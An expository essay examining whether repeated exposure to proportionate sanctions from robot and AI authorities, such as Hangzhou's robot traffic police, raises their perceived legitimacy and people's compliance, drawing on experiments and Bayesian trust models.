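# Compliance with Robot and AI Authority: Perceived Legitimacy and Repeated Exposure to Its Decisions

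## The hypothesis and where it came from

A machine authority is a robot, algorithm or AI system that commands, judges or punishes people who are supposed to obey it. A speed camera that triggers fines is a simple example. Researchers in psychology, law and robotics study when people comply with such machines, whether they think the machines have the right to give orders, and how experience changes both. Kim and Phillips (2021) suggested in *Humans' Assessment of Robots as Moral Regulators* that people who repeatedly see a robot punish in proportion to the offence will come to regard it as a legitimate authority and become more willing to comply with it.

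Robots in Hangzhou, a city in eastern China, now do something close to this every day. On 1 May 2026 the traffic police put 15 of them on duty around West Lake and in the main commercial districts. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a machine 1.88 metres tall, on four wheels, with a black police cap and a reflective vest. Its cameras detect riders who have no helmet or have stopped past the line, and it reprimands them aloud. "The gentleman in black, your vehicle has gone past the stop line," it told one rider, and asked him to reverse, which he did immediately. If a rider ignores three reminders, the system sends a record of the violation to the police. By late June the robots had issued more than 25,000 warnings, an average of one every minute and 43 seconds of active duty.

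The count has since passed 230,000, according to police figures reported in September by 盛 and 李 (2026) in *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次*. SUPCON Information, the company that makes the robots, says they have helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line violations by more than 40 per cent. Reuters could not verify that figure, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Even if it is right, it does not show whether riders have come to accept the robot as a proper authority or have only learned that a camera watches the crossing. Popa (2026) explains in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that the robots issue no penalties and that a human officer decides what to do with the files they send. So the only direct consequence a rider faces from the robot is a public telling-off. Will riders obey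 it more as its record grows, and if so, will it be because they think better of it?

### The proposal

When Kim and Phillips presented their paper at a symposium in the autumn of 2021, robots of this kind were only starting to appear on the street. Singapore had begun a three-week trial of a patrol robot called Xavier on 5 September. New Straits Times (2021) reported that it looked for badly parked bicycles, large gatherings and people smoking where they shouldn't. The paper uses the term *moral regulator* for a machine that goes further by intervening when a person breaks a norm and punishing that person.

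*Castigation by Robot* (2022), a book chapter on the ethics of robots that punish, briefly argues that a robot in a position of authority will need the ability to punish. Such positions often require it, because punishment helps enforce norms. Kim and Phillips leave aside whether such a robot would be a good thing and ask the psychological questions of how people would see it and what would make them go along with it.

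They propose an answer but ran no experiment for the paper and report no data. They draw on theories in psychology and law, a field in which Tom Tyler's work on why people obey the law is central, to develop four hypotheses and a conceptual framework for building a robot that could do the job. The framework includes a feedback loop through which the robot would adjust its punishments.

In the hypotheses, a sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, and it can be as light as the Hangzhou robot's rebuke or as heavy as a fine or physical restraint. Proportionality is how well the severity of the sanction matches the severity of the violation. If a cyclist stops half a metre past the line, a spoken warning is about proportionate, while confiscating the bike would be over-punishment. A spoken warning for knocking down a pedestrian would be under-punishment.

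Outcome fairness is whether the result of a decision seems deserved, and procedural fairness is whether the way the authority reached it seems fair. A rider may accept the outcome as fair, admitting that she was over the line and deserved the robot's warning, but still resent the procedure as unfair because the robot gave her no chance to explain that she had swerved to let an ambulance through.

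Kim and Phillips take their definition of legitimacy from organisational research. Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) defines it as a general perception or assumption that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some social system. A rider who thinks the city was right to post a robot at the crossing sees the robot as legitimate in this sense, and can still do so when it warns her by mistake. Because the definition concerns what people believe, they can see an authority as legitimate even if it has no good claim to its power.

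Suchman also distinguished three reasons people may see an authority as legitimate. It may serve their interests (the crossing is safer for me), they may approve of it morally (it treats riders as they deserve), or they may have come to take it for granted, as they do a traffic light. Fair punishment should build legitimacy through moral approval. But months of exposure could also lead people to take a robot for granted, whether or not it punished fairly, and they might call it legitimate in a survey for either reason.

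Compliance means doing what an authority orders or accepting its sanction. The rider in black complied when he reversed. Someone who reads about the robot in a questionnaire and ticks "I would reverse" has only stated a willingness to comply.

With these terms the hypotheses are easy to state. People should find a robot's punishment fairer when it fits the violation than when it is too harsh or too lenient. A robot whose punishments seem fair should gain legitimacy as a moral regulator. People should be more willing to accept and comply with the decisions of a robot they see as legitimate. The fourth hypothesis adds time, and it is really a chain of five steps:

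1. A person is exposed, again and again, to a robot that punishes in proportion to the violation.
2. The person perceives these punishments as fair.
3. The fair punishments pile up as evidence that the robot is competent to judge.
4. On the strength of that evidence, the person comes to see the robot as a legitimate moral regulator.
5. The person becomes more willing to accept the robot's decisions and to comply with them.

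Each step depends on the one before it, so the hypothesis fails if any step fails. For instance, people might well find a robot's punishments fair and still think that a robot should not be punishing people.

### Why a robot would have to earn its standing

Kim and Phillips expected people to give a robot less standing than a human at first. A new police officer gets some standing from the uniform and from earlier officers, while a robot has no such predecessors, and people have reason to wonder whether it can judge wrongdoing at all. If people gave robots and humans the same standing from the first day, the chain would matter little.

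Kim and Phillips had some evidence for this expectation. They cite a working paper, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021), which found that laypeople see human judges as fairer than artificial ones. The journal version (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes the two experiments in full. In the first, 1,710 American participants each read one short story about a man who was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the story described the decision-maker as highly competent in both cases. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and those who read about the algorithm gave ratings 0.466 points lower on average. The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants, and the gap was 0.578 points.

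The gap is modest, at half a point on a seven-point scale. Chen and colleagues estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3 per cent, and the sense that John had had a chance to speak for only 2.0 per cent. If people rate a machine lower mainly because they doubt its accuracy, then a long run of sound decisions is the right kind of remedy, and the third step of the chain looks plausible. The researchers also suggest that the gap may shrink in fields where people can see figures showing that the algorithm is more accurate.

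There are reasons for caution, though. The stories described the algorithm as accurate, but participants still gave it low fairness ratings. Seeing a machine make correct decisions may persuade people when a written assurance does not, but the experiments didn't test this, because each participant only read about one decision. They also measured procedural fairness, whereas proportionality mostly concerns outcomes. And a low fairness rating does not necessarily mean low legitimacy, although legal psychologists have found that the two tend to go together in human courts.

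More recent work suggests that the starting deficit depends on whether the machine acts alone. In two further experiments with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found that the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, and kept the final say, though among Black liberal participants it only narrowed. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people rated hybrid decisions much like human ones and rated AI-only decisions lower. Hangzhou's arrangement looks more like the hybrid, because officers decide what follows from a robot's report. Its robots may therefore have started with a smaller deficit, which makes them an imperfect test of a hypothesis about how machines gain legitimacy.

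### What the wording leaves open

Kim and Phillips do not specify whether the person exposed to the robot's decisions is the one it punishes or an onlooker. In Hangzhou, anyone who waits at a crossing for a few minutes has a good chance of hearing the robot rebuke somebody else, while a careful rider may never be rebuked herself. These experiences are so different that a result from one group can't be assumed to hold for the other. The punished rider has a motive to find the sanction unfair, and she also learns that the robot catches people. If that lesson makes her offend less, which criminologists call specific deterrence, her opinion of the robot need not have changed. An onlooker has less at stake and sees more cases, so she is better placed to judge whether the robot treats similar cases the same way, though she rarely knows the facts of any of them.

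The hypothesis also predicts willingness, which is easier to express than to act on. A survey respondent can say that he would accept a robot's fine without having to pay one. Observed behaviour is also hard to interpret, because the same act can have different motives. The rider who backed up behind the line may have respected the robot, feared the police, or felt embarrassed in front of a crowd.

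The paper also doesn't specify how much exposure the effect requires. Ten punishments might be enough, or a thousand, and the effect might build steadily or level off after the first few. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If an experimenter shows people ten fair punishments and finds no change, a defender can reply that twenty would have worked.

The order of events may matter as much as their number. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), participants played a Space Invaders game in which a robot could help them or their competitor. When the robot was unfair early on, perceptions of its fairness did not seem to recover later in the game. The parallel is loose because the robot was sharing out help, not punishing anyone. But if something similar holds for sanctions, a robot that starts badly could get little credit for a long and decent record afterwards.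 Mistakes are certain in any large deployment. SUPCON says its robots recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but that could still mean thousands of mistaken warnings among 230,000.

### What would count as support

The claim that proportionate punishment seems fair is the easiest to test. An experimenter would hold the violation fixed, randomly vary the severity of the robot's sanction, and ask people how fair the sanction was. If the claim is right, ratings should be highest for proportionate sanctions and lower for harsher or more lenient ones. If ratings fall only for harsher sanctions, people are rewarding leniency and proportionality matters little.

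Testing the claim about accumulating evidence requires following the same people over many decisions and repeatedly measuring how competent they think the robot is. It also requires a comparison robot that gives disproportionate punishments just as often. Otherwise, ratings could rise just because people have become familiar with the robot.

To show that fairness and competence produce legitimacy, researchers need to measure legitimacy without just asking about fairness in other words. They could ask whether the robot should keep its role and whether people ought to accept its rulings even when they disagree. Then they would have to vary how fairly the robot acts and see whether the answers change.

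The step from legitimacy to compliance is the hardest to test. A study needs to measure behaviour that requires some sacrifice, and to vary legitimacy while keeping the chance of getting caught constant. It would be better still to observe people when the robot is not watching, because fear of detection should then disappear while any respect for the robot's authority should remain.

Even all of this would leave the order of causes uncertain. The claim that fairness raises compliance *through* legitimacy is a claim of mediation, meaning that one variable affects another by way of a third. Mediation is hard to prove, as Chen and colleagues explain. Researchers can assign people at random to a fair or an unfair robot, but they usually cannot also set people's beliefs about its legitimacy independently. So they assume that, once they have adjusted for the traits they measured, nothing else about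 a person, such as a general trust in authorities, affects both the belief and the behaviour. Chen and colleagues call the assumption they needed for their own analysis a strong one that no data can verify. A study that measured fairness, legitimacy and compliance in a single questionnaire, after a single encounter, would need a similar assumption and could not show the effect of repeated exposure.

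## When a machine's punishment seems fair

Kim and Phillips propose a chain of claims, beginning with the claim that people will judge a robot's punishment fairer when its severity matches that of the violation. They take this from the theory of retributive justice, which holds that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong they did, whether or not it will prevent future wrongs.

For deterrence, by contrast, the standard economic analysis of law enforcement, which leaves fairness out, sets the best fine at the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. If stopping past the line does 10 yuan's worth of harm and the police catch one rider in fifty, the fine should be 500 yuan. A retributivist would call that over-punishment, because the fine also covers the harm done by the forty-nine riders who weren't caught. If a robot caught every rider, the deterrent fine would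 fall to 10 yuan, and both principles would give the same fine. Proportionate punishment may therefore be easier to achieve with machines that detect violations reliably than with police officers.

### When people punish people

Kim and Phillips cite psychological research going back to 1981 which found that people tend to see proportionate punishment as fair. On disproportionate punishment, they cite Wagstaff and Preece (1997), *Is overpunishment fairer than underpunishment?*, in which people had to choose between a penalty that was too heavy and one that was too light, both equally far from the ideal. People clearly preferred the heavy penalty when the offence was serious, but had no preference when it was minor. In a third study, people still preferred the heavy penalty for serious offences even when it was 30 per cent further from the ideal than the light one.

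Wagstaff and Preece could not easily explain this with the theories they had set out to test. Under equity theory, for example, people want everyone to get what they deserve, so they have no obvious reason to prefer one miss to another of the same size. The researchers instead suggested negative reciprocity, the urge to return harm for harm.

Kim and Phillips apply both results to robots. They predict that people will think it fairer for a robot to over-punish a severe violation than to under-punish it, and that the two errors will seem equally fair for a mild violation. If they are right, a robot that is unsure how to punish a severe violation should lean towards harshness. But Wagstaff and Preece's participants were choosing between two bad penalties imposed by people. They may have thought neither was fair, and they might give a machine less latitude.

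### How harshly a robot may rebuke someone

The experiments on robots have used words instead of fines. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, analysed the answers of 58 Americans who had watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students to play Battleship. After one student leaves the room, the other makes an improper request, asking the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. The robot either gently asks whether the student is sure about asking this or openly rebukes the student, saying the request is wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations and rated the robot's harshness from 0 to 100, where 50 meant about right.

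On average, participants rated the gentle question about right for the hint and the rebuke about right for the wallet. They found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, with a Bayes factor of almost 89,000. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The evidence that the gentle question was too soft for the wallet was far weaker, with a Bayes factor of 2.7, which many researchers would call inconclusive. Participants clearly liked the robot less only after it had rebuked someone for wanting a hint. Jackson and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of gentleness.

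This is the opposite of the advice that follows from Wagstaff and Preece, though the results don't strictly conflict. Jackson and colleagues never showed a reply that was too harsh for the wallet request, so their participants had no chance to prefer harshness in a serious case. Their result for the mild request, though, counts against Kim and Phillips's prediction that the direction of the error won't matter. Even there the evidence is indirect, because it concerns liking rather than fairness, and a football fan can dislike a referee whose decisions she thinks are fair.

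In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) tested a wider range of requests and replies. They had 31 people from an engineering university each play a character called Riley in a room with a Furhat, a talking robot head. Riley's teammate Sam has gone to the restroom, and Riley asks the robot to hand over the code Sam needs to collect his pay, to cheat on their recorded time, to agree that Sam is incompetent, or to join in a harmless prank. Each participant tried every request with every reply.

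The four replies came from politeness theory, a branch of linguistics that studies how people soften remarks that threaten someone's public image or freedom of action. The blunt one was "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." The formal one was an apology and a reminder to Riley that "on this team, we don't ask such things." The two indirect ones were a chummy, passive-aggressive hint that began "Hey friend" and a vague expression of surprise.

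In *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2025), Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 200 people, nearly all in North America. Each watched four videos of about ten seconds. The table gives their average ratings on seven-point scales. For fit, 4 means the reply was as harsh as the request deserved, and a lower number means it was too polite.

| Robot's reply | Harshness | Fit with the request | Appropriateness | Likely effectiveness |
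|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusal | 3.83 | 3.75 | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Chummy hint | 3.18 | 3.39 | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Formal apology | 2.25 | 2.90 | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Vague surprise | 3.13 | 3.35 | 5.14 | 4.05 |

People rated the formal apology the worst fit of the four replies but also the most appropriate, as in the original experiment. So people can think that a robot's reply is gentler than the offence deserves and still think it is the right reply for a robot to give. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that a robot earns approval by matching the punishment to the violation.

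Mott and colleagues drew a different lesson, which they call *bounded proportionality*. They argue that a robot should respond more harshly to worse violations, but always in direct language. It should use the blunt refusal for requests with material consequences, such as taking the pay code, and the formal apology for social offences, such as insulting Sam. The 2024 results partly support this. Participants thought the two direct replies were about equally appropriate when Riley wanted the pay code, but for the insult they rated the apology as more appropriate than the blunt refusal (5.68 versus 4.45).

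This pattern faded in the larger experiment. The data suggested that the most effective reply did not depend on the request, and were inconclusive about whether the most appropriate reply did. Mott and colleagues take this to mean that people prefer bounded proportionality whatever the violation. But if people prefer the same replies whatever the violation, that supports directness, not proportionality. Their specific hypothesis about proportionality was that replies would seem best matched when the robot followed the human pattern of politeness, and it failed in both experiments.

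They suspect that their requests covered too narrow a range, since Riley never slaps anyone or uses hate speech. They may be right, but participants' ratings of the requests' wrongness varied widely, from 3.57 for the prank to 6.52 for the pay code on a seven-point scale. The narrow range of replies seems a bigger problem. Even the blunt refusal fell, on average, on the polite side of the harshness scale, so the online experiment mostly compared degrees of leniency and provided little evidence about over-punishment.

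The participants' written comments suggest another difficulty. About 65 of the 200 wanted to know how the robot judged severity or about the people's history with each other. One said that a harsher reply would be justified if Riley had asked for such things before. About 20 brought up the data the robot collected and who might receive it, and some wanted to know whether it would report the incident. These details affect how severe the sanction is. For example, the Hangzhou robot's third reminder may use the same words as its first, but it comes just before a file goes to the police.

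In these experiments, researchers asked people about harshness, liking, fit, appropriateness and effectiveness, but not whether the robot's response was fair. The robots refused improper requests; they did not punish anyone for harming a victim. Kim and Phillips pointed out in 2021 that fairness in such cases still needed study. These later experiments are closely related to that question but don't answer it.

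### The same decision from a person and from a machine

How fair a punishment seems might also depend on who imposes it, whatever its size. Kim and Phillips found mixed evidence on this. They report that people in Araujo and colleagues' *In AI we trust?* (2020) rated an AI's decisions about whether to start a criminal case as fairer than a human's, but not its decisions about whether to issue a parking ticket. Chen and colleagues' courtroom experiments, described in the previous section, instead favoured human judges.

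The type of decision is a more likely explanation for the difference than the stakes. Chen and colleagues' participants preferred a human to decide a camera refund as well as a prison case, so high stakes can't be what turns people against the machine. Deciding whether to open a case looks like checking evidence against a standard, while fixing a sentence means weighing up a person. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reviews earlier research in which people were willing to give analytical tasks to an algorithm but reluctant to give it social or moral ones. If this is the reason, people should accept a robot enforcing a stop line more readily than one deciding what punishment a rider deserves for crossing it.

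Chugunova and Luhan's own experiment suggests that the conflict also arises because researchers measure different things. They recruited 212 people, almost all students, for an online experiment in which most of them earned tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (a puzzle). The researchers then paired these participants and let each choose whether an uninvolved person told to be fair or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. The algorithm imitated the choices of 506 people in an earlier survey. For instance, 76 per cent of those people had left one kind of unequal earnings from effort unchanged, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76 per cent.

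People chose the algorithm about 63 per cent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to do so mainly to avoid a biased human. In some sessions, they therefore told the pair and the decision-maker which of two paintings each of them preferred, because even such a trivial detail can make people favour their own group. The algorithm's share was almost the same in those sessions, at 64 per cent.

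When the participants later saw what had happened to their tokens and rated the fairness of each decision, they now favoured the human. After allowing for the outcome, Chugunova and Luhan found that human decisions were rated about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale. This small difference was not very robust. It shrank to an eighth of a point and was no longer statistically significant in another analysis, which used a different statistical method and added participants who had no choice of decision-maker.

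The same people preferred to have an algorithm decide and then thought slightly less of its decisions. The two findings are consistent, because people chose between the two kinds of decision-maker without knowing the outcome, but rated a particular decision knowing whether it had cost them money. A survey about who should decide and an experiment about whether a decision was fair can therefore give opposite results for the same machine. The ratings matter more for Kim and Phillips's hypothesis, because people living with a robot would be reacting to particular punishments and would seldom get to choose who imposed them.

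In the 2026 courtroom experiments, the gap mostly closed when a human kept the final say. The findings may therefore also conflict because participants in the older studies pictured different arrangements when they read that an AI would "decide".

The largest effect in *Ruled by robots* was a 1.38-point drop in fairness ratings when a decision followed no consistent principle. One such decision equalised the tokens from talent but not those from luck, which none of the standard theories of fairness would justify. The drop was about as large for human decisions as for the algorithm's, and more than five times the size of the advantage human decisions had in fairness ratings. However, participants did not rate a decision as less fair for following a principle other than their own.

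This gives some support to the first link, since it suggests that what a machine decides matters much more than the fact that it is a machine. But it also suggests that consistency may explain some of the effect that Kim and Phillips attribute to proportionality. A rider might accept a scale of penalties that she thinks is a little too strict, as long as the robot applies it to everybody. The parallel is limited because these participants were dividing earnings and nobody had done anything wrong. The public goods experiment in a later section is a closer parallel, since it involves human and computer punishers.

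### A robot that asks whether it went too far

Kim and Phillips recognise that what counts as a proportionate punishment varies between groups and changes over time, and they propose that the robot learn it from feedback. The robot estimates how severe a violation is and imposes a punishment to match. It then asks third parties, who are neither the offender nor the victim, whether the punishment was just right, too strong or too weak. It uses their answers to correct how it matches punishment to severity for the next violation.

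They give no formula for the correction, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a robot grades its sanctions from 0 to 10 and starts by giving a 6 to riders who stop past the line. It asks 20 onlookers. Twelve say this was too strong, five say it was just right and three say it was too weak. A simple rule for the correction would be:

new level = old level + 2 × (share saying "too weak" − share saying "too strong")

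The shares are 0.15 and 0.60, so the new level is 6 + 2 × (0.15 − 0.60) = 5.1. After the next such violation, four onlookers out of 20 say "too weak" and eight say "too strong", so the level falls to 5.1 + 2 × (0.20 − 0.40) = 4.7. If five of the next 20 say "too weak", five say "too strong" and ten are satisfied, the level stays at 4.7. With a multiplier larger than 2, the robot would learn faster, but a single unusual crowd could move the level too far.

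The robot has to make mistakes to learn, and it makes the largest ones at the start. If first impressions of a robot's fairness are as hard to repair as they seemed to be in the Space Invaders experiment, people may still see the robot as unfair after it has improved. A designer could avoid some of these early mistakes by surveying people about hypothetical cases before putting the robot on the street.

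### When the raters disagree or are wrong

This rule fails when the public is divided. Suppose that ten of the 20 onlookers think the right level is 2 and the other ten think it is 8. At any level in between, ten people say "too strong", ten say "too weak", and the correction is zero. A robot that starts at 3 or 5 will stay there, and its level will look stable even though no one thinks the punishment is right. A designer would need to track the number of satisfied people as well as the balance of complaints.

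Kim and Phillips suggest that the proper punishment may depend on the offender's group. That would help if each group kept to itself, but at a city crossing, two riders from different groups who stopped at the same spot would receive different sanctions. To onlookers, this would look like the inconsistency that Chugunova and Luhan's participants strongly disliked.

Groups can also disagree about how much a given sanction hurts. In Finland, some fines rise with the offender's income. *Should fines depend on offenders incomes* compares Finnish respondents with people in countries where fines are fixed, and finds that the Finns support their own system significantly more strongly. The Finns also differ from the others in their beliefs about how income relates to well-being, and so about how much the same fine burdens a rich person and a poor one. A Finn who calls a fixed fine "too weak" may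 mean only that this driver could easily afford it. She can't explain this using the robot's three possible answers, and the robot would raise the fine for everyone.

Biased raters can lead the robot to punish one group more harshly for the same offence. Suppose onlookers are satisfied on balance with a level of 5 for most riders but resent delivery couriers, and when a courier gets a 5, 12 out of 20 call it too weak and 3 call it too strong. If the robot keeps a separate record for couriers, the rule raises their sanction to 5 + 2 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 5.9 after one round. Kim and Phillips acknowledge that nothing in their framework would prevent this. They chose third parties so that the robot would not simply adopt the victim's or the offender's view, but they cannot guarantee that third parties are unbiased. Hiding the offender's identity from the raters would help, although onlookers at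 the crossing would already have seen the courier's uniform.

Leaving out the offender is also a problem, because the robot most needs that person's compliance. In four studies with 1,189 participants, *Making sense of punishment* (de Vel-Palumbo, 2023) tested whether people's reactions to being punished depend on what they think the punisher is trying to do. The findings suggest that a respectful delivery changes the motives they see behind the punishment. A robot could therefore choose a punishment that bystanders consider neither too strong nor too weak and still provoke the offender by the way it speaks, and the bystanders' answers about severity would not reveal the problem.

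Kim and Phillips also limit their framework to cases with a clear offender and a clear victim. That excludes one of the main violations the Hangzhou robots look for, because a rider without a helmet mostly endangers herself.

A more basic problem emerges from Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*. They wrote down a deliberately simple model of how a robot might choose its words after a violation, and then explained why it was too simple. The model adds up a moral benefit and a social cost. The moral benefit comes from correcting people's beliefs about how serious the violation was. If *a* is its actual severity, *b* the severity that an observer believes it has, and *c* the severity that the robot's words convey, the benefit for that observer is:

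|*a* − *b*| − |*a* − *c*|

For example, if an insult has a severity of 8 (*a*), an observer thinks it is a 3, and the robot's rebuke conveys a 7 (*c*), the benefit is 5 − 1 = 4. An added penalty for dishonesty can give more weight to any gap between *a* and *c*. The social cost for each observer is how much the rebuke threatens the offender's public image, multiplied by how much the offender cares about that observer's opinion. The robot adds up the benefits and social costs for everyone present and picks the words with the best total.

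The moral part is greatest when the robot conveys exactly the true severity of the offence, while the social part is always greater for a milder rebuke. If the threat to the offender's image rises in a straight line with the severity conveyed, each extra point of severity, up to the true level, adds the same moral benefit and the same social harm as the one before. The best rebuke is then either fully honest or as mild as possible, never something in between. The number of onlookers doesn't change which is better, because it multiplies both the benefit and the harm.

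Wen and Williams doubt that the offender's loss of face grows in proportion to the audience, since losing face in front of 112 people is hardly worse than in front of 102, whereas twelve witnesses are much worse than two. If the model reflected this, extra onlookers would add more benefit than harm, and the model would produce plainer rebukes in a crowd. They also note that observers differ. A victim may welcome the rebuke or resent the robot for speaking on her behalf, and a bystander who has done the same thing may feel embarrassed too. Some shame may even do the offender good, as Confucian ethics holds, but a robot that gave shame too much weight might look for chances to humiliate people.

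The robot in this model tries to correct observers' opinions of a violation, while Kim and Phillips's robot adjusts its punishments in response to observers' feedback. Suppose most people in a workplace think that insulting a junior colleague is harmless. Wen and Williams's robot would have more reason to speak up, because more people would hold mistaken beliefs. Kim and Phillips's robot would receive complaints that its rebukes were too strong and would soften them until the complaints balanced. Its colleagues would then rate its punishments as fair, but the high ratings would show only that the robot had learned their standards, not that those standards were good.

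## How repeated decisions change beliefs about a machine's competence

A single fair punishment is weak evidence that a robot can judge, because the robot may have got the case right by luck. Kim and Phillips expect people who see many fair punishments to "accumulate evidence for the robot's capacity to decide fair punishment". They don't specify how much each fair punishment should count in the robot's favor or how much a mistake should count against it. Researchers who study trust in automation have a mathematical model that specifies both for machines such as threat detectors, and it extends easily to sanctions.

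### Counting fitting and unfitting sanctions

Imagine an onlooker who wants to know what share of a robot's sanctions fit the violation. She can't be sure of the share, so she gives some credence to every value between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution describes a belief like this with two numbers, α and β, which act as running tallies for and against the robot. Her best estimate of its competence is the mean of the distribution:

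estimated competence = α / (α + β)

The starting tallies reflect what she expected before she saw the robot do anything. Each fitting sanction adds a weight *s* to α, and each unfitting one adds a weight *f* to β. If both weights are 1, she is following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief from evidence. If *f* is larger than *s*, she gives the robot's mistakes more weight than its successes.

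The numbers in the table are only an illustration. The onlooker starts out sceptical and gives each fitting sanction a weight of 1 and each unfitting one a weight of 5.

| What she sees | α | β | Estimated competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 10 fitting sanctions | 12 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 1 unfitting sanction | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| 20 more fitting sanctions | 32 | 8 | 0.80 |

It takes 20 good sanctions to restore her estimate of the machine's competence after one bad one. If she had given the bad one a weight of 1, her estimate would have fallen only to 0.75, and four good ones would have restored it.

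The model also limits what exposure can achieve. If a constant share *r* of the robot's sanctions fit, her estimate eventually settles at:

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

With the weights in the table, if 95 per cent of a robot's sanctions are proportionate, her estimate of the robot levels off at 0.79, even after thousands of sanctions. If 77 per cent are proportionate, her estimate levels off at about 0.40, where it started. A robot could therefore punish proportionately three times out of four and still lower her estimate slightly.

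A mistake lowers her estimate most when she has seen few other sanctions. If it is the first thing she sees, her estimate falls from 0.40 to 0.20, but after 100 fitting sanctions it falls only from 0.97 to 0.93. Her final estimate depends only on how many sanctions of each kind she has seen, so ten fitting sanctions and one unfitting one bring it to 0.60 in any order. Real people may be less forgiving of a bad start, as the Space Invaders experiment suggested, in which case a designer who relied on the Beta model would worry too little about the robot's first week.

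### How closely people follow the model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested the model on records of 39 people who each worked with four simulated drones for 100 rounds. The participants steered the drones while checking the drones' photographs for threats. A detector, which was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, told them whether it had found one. After each round, the participants rated their trust in the detector. Trust isn't quite the same as belief in competence, but the two are close here because the detector's only job was to detect threats.

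Guo and Yang estimated each person's two starting tallies and two weights, using the other 38 people's records as a guide along with the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. They then predicted the person's remaining ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Guo and Yang left out behavioural data that the older models can use. The new model's error also rose to 0.085 when it received a new rating only every 25 rounds. Still, it tracked most people's trust well and captured how that trust levelled off.

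The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang found three types of people, whom they called Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators. The Bayesians' trust followed the model, the disbelievers' trust stayed very low whatever the detector did, and the oscillators' trust varied too much to predict. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) found the same types in a different kind of task. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) also found them, using a surveillance task similar to Guo and Yang's but with a less accurate detector, which was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time. Of its 130 participants, 91 were Bayesians, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators.

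Their estimates suggest that beliefs can be very slow to change. The average Bayesian started with tallies of 232 and 128, and each success or failure added only about 2. With these averages, 70 successes and 30 failures would raise trust from 0.64 to 0.68. The average disbeliever started at about 0.18 and gave a failure 15 times the weight of a success. Someone with those numbers would need to see more than 600 correct decisions in a row before her trust reached 0.50.

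These calculations are rough. A group's averages may not describe any of its members, and the model uses the same tallies to account for how steadily people move the rating slider, which could make people look more stubborn than they are. Even so, the onlooker in the table, who starts with tallies of 2 and 3, is probably too easy to persuade.

The disbelievers are a problem for the hypothesis because they had the most room to change their minds and did so the least. They made up about a fifth of the participants. Before the experiment, they expected less from automation than the others did, and they accepted the detector's output without checking in only 18 per cent of rounds, compared with 42 per cent for the Bayesians. If people divide in the same way over a robot that punishes, a long record of fair sanctions may mostly persuade those who were already open to it.

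### Whether errors weigh more than successes

The illustration gave a mistake five times the weight of a success. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how single successes and failures change trust. Its 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 rounds, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. A computerised aid suggested an answer, and the participants made a final choice, saw whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

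Bad advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, while good advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. For example, in rounds where the participant was right both before and after the advice, trust fell by 3.7 points after bad advice and rose by 1.2 after good advice, so the drop was about three times as large as the rise.

Much of this gap could be arithmetic, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that people judge errors more severely. When trust is high, it has more room to fall than to rise. In the Beta model with equal weights, a failure at a trust level of 70 lowers trust 2.3 times (70/30) as much as a success raises it. Trust at the end of the experiment averaged about 70 across the three levels of reliability, so equal weights would explain most of the 3-to-1 ratio. Chung and Yang's estimates fit this explanation. Across all their participants, failures had an average weight of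 2.57 and successes 1.64, but the disbelievers account for the difference. The Bayesians gave successes slightly more weight than failures.

If an onlooker starts with a low opinion of a robot, such as an estimate of 0.40, and gives fitting and unfitting sanctions equal weight, a fitting sanction raises her opinion by more than an unfitting one lowers it. This is because a mistake surprises her less than a good decision does.

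How much an error reduces trust also depends on its consequences. When participants had been right at first but followed bad advice to a wrong final answer, their trust fell by 5.0 points. It fell by only 3.7 when they kept their own answer and got the round right, though the advice was equally bad. By analogy, a robot that mistakenly reported a rider to the police might lose less respect if an officer dismissed the report than if the rider had to pay a fine. That would be another advantage of Hangzhou's arrangement.

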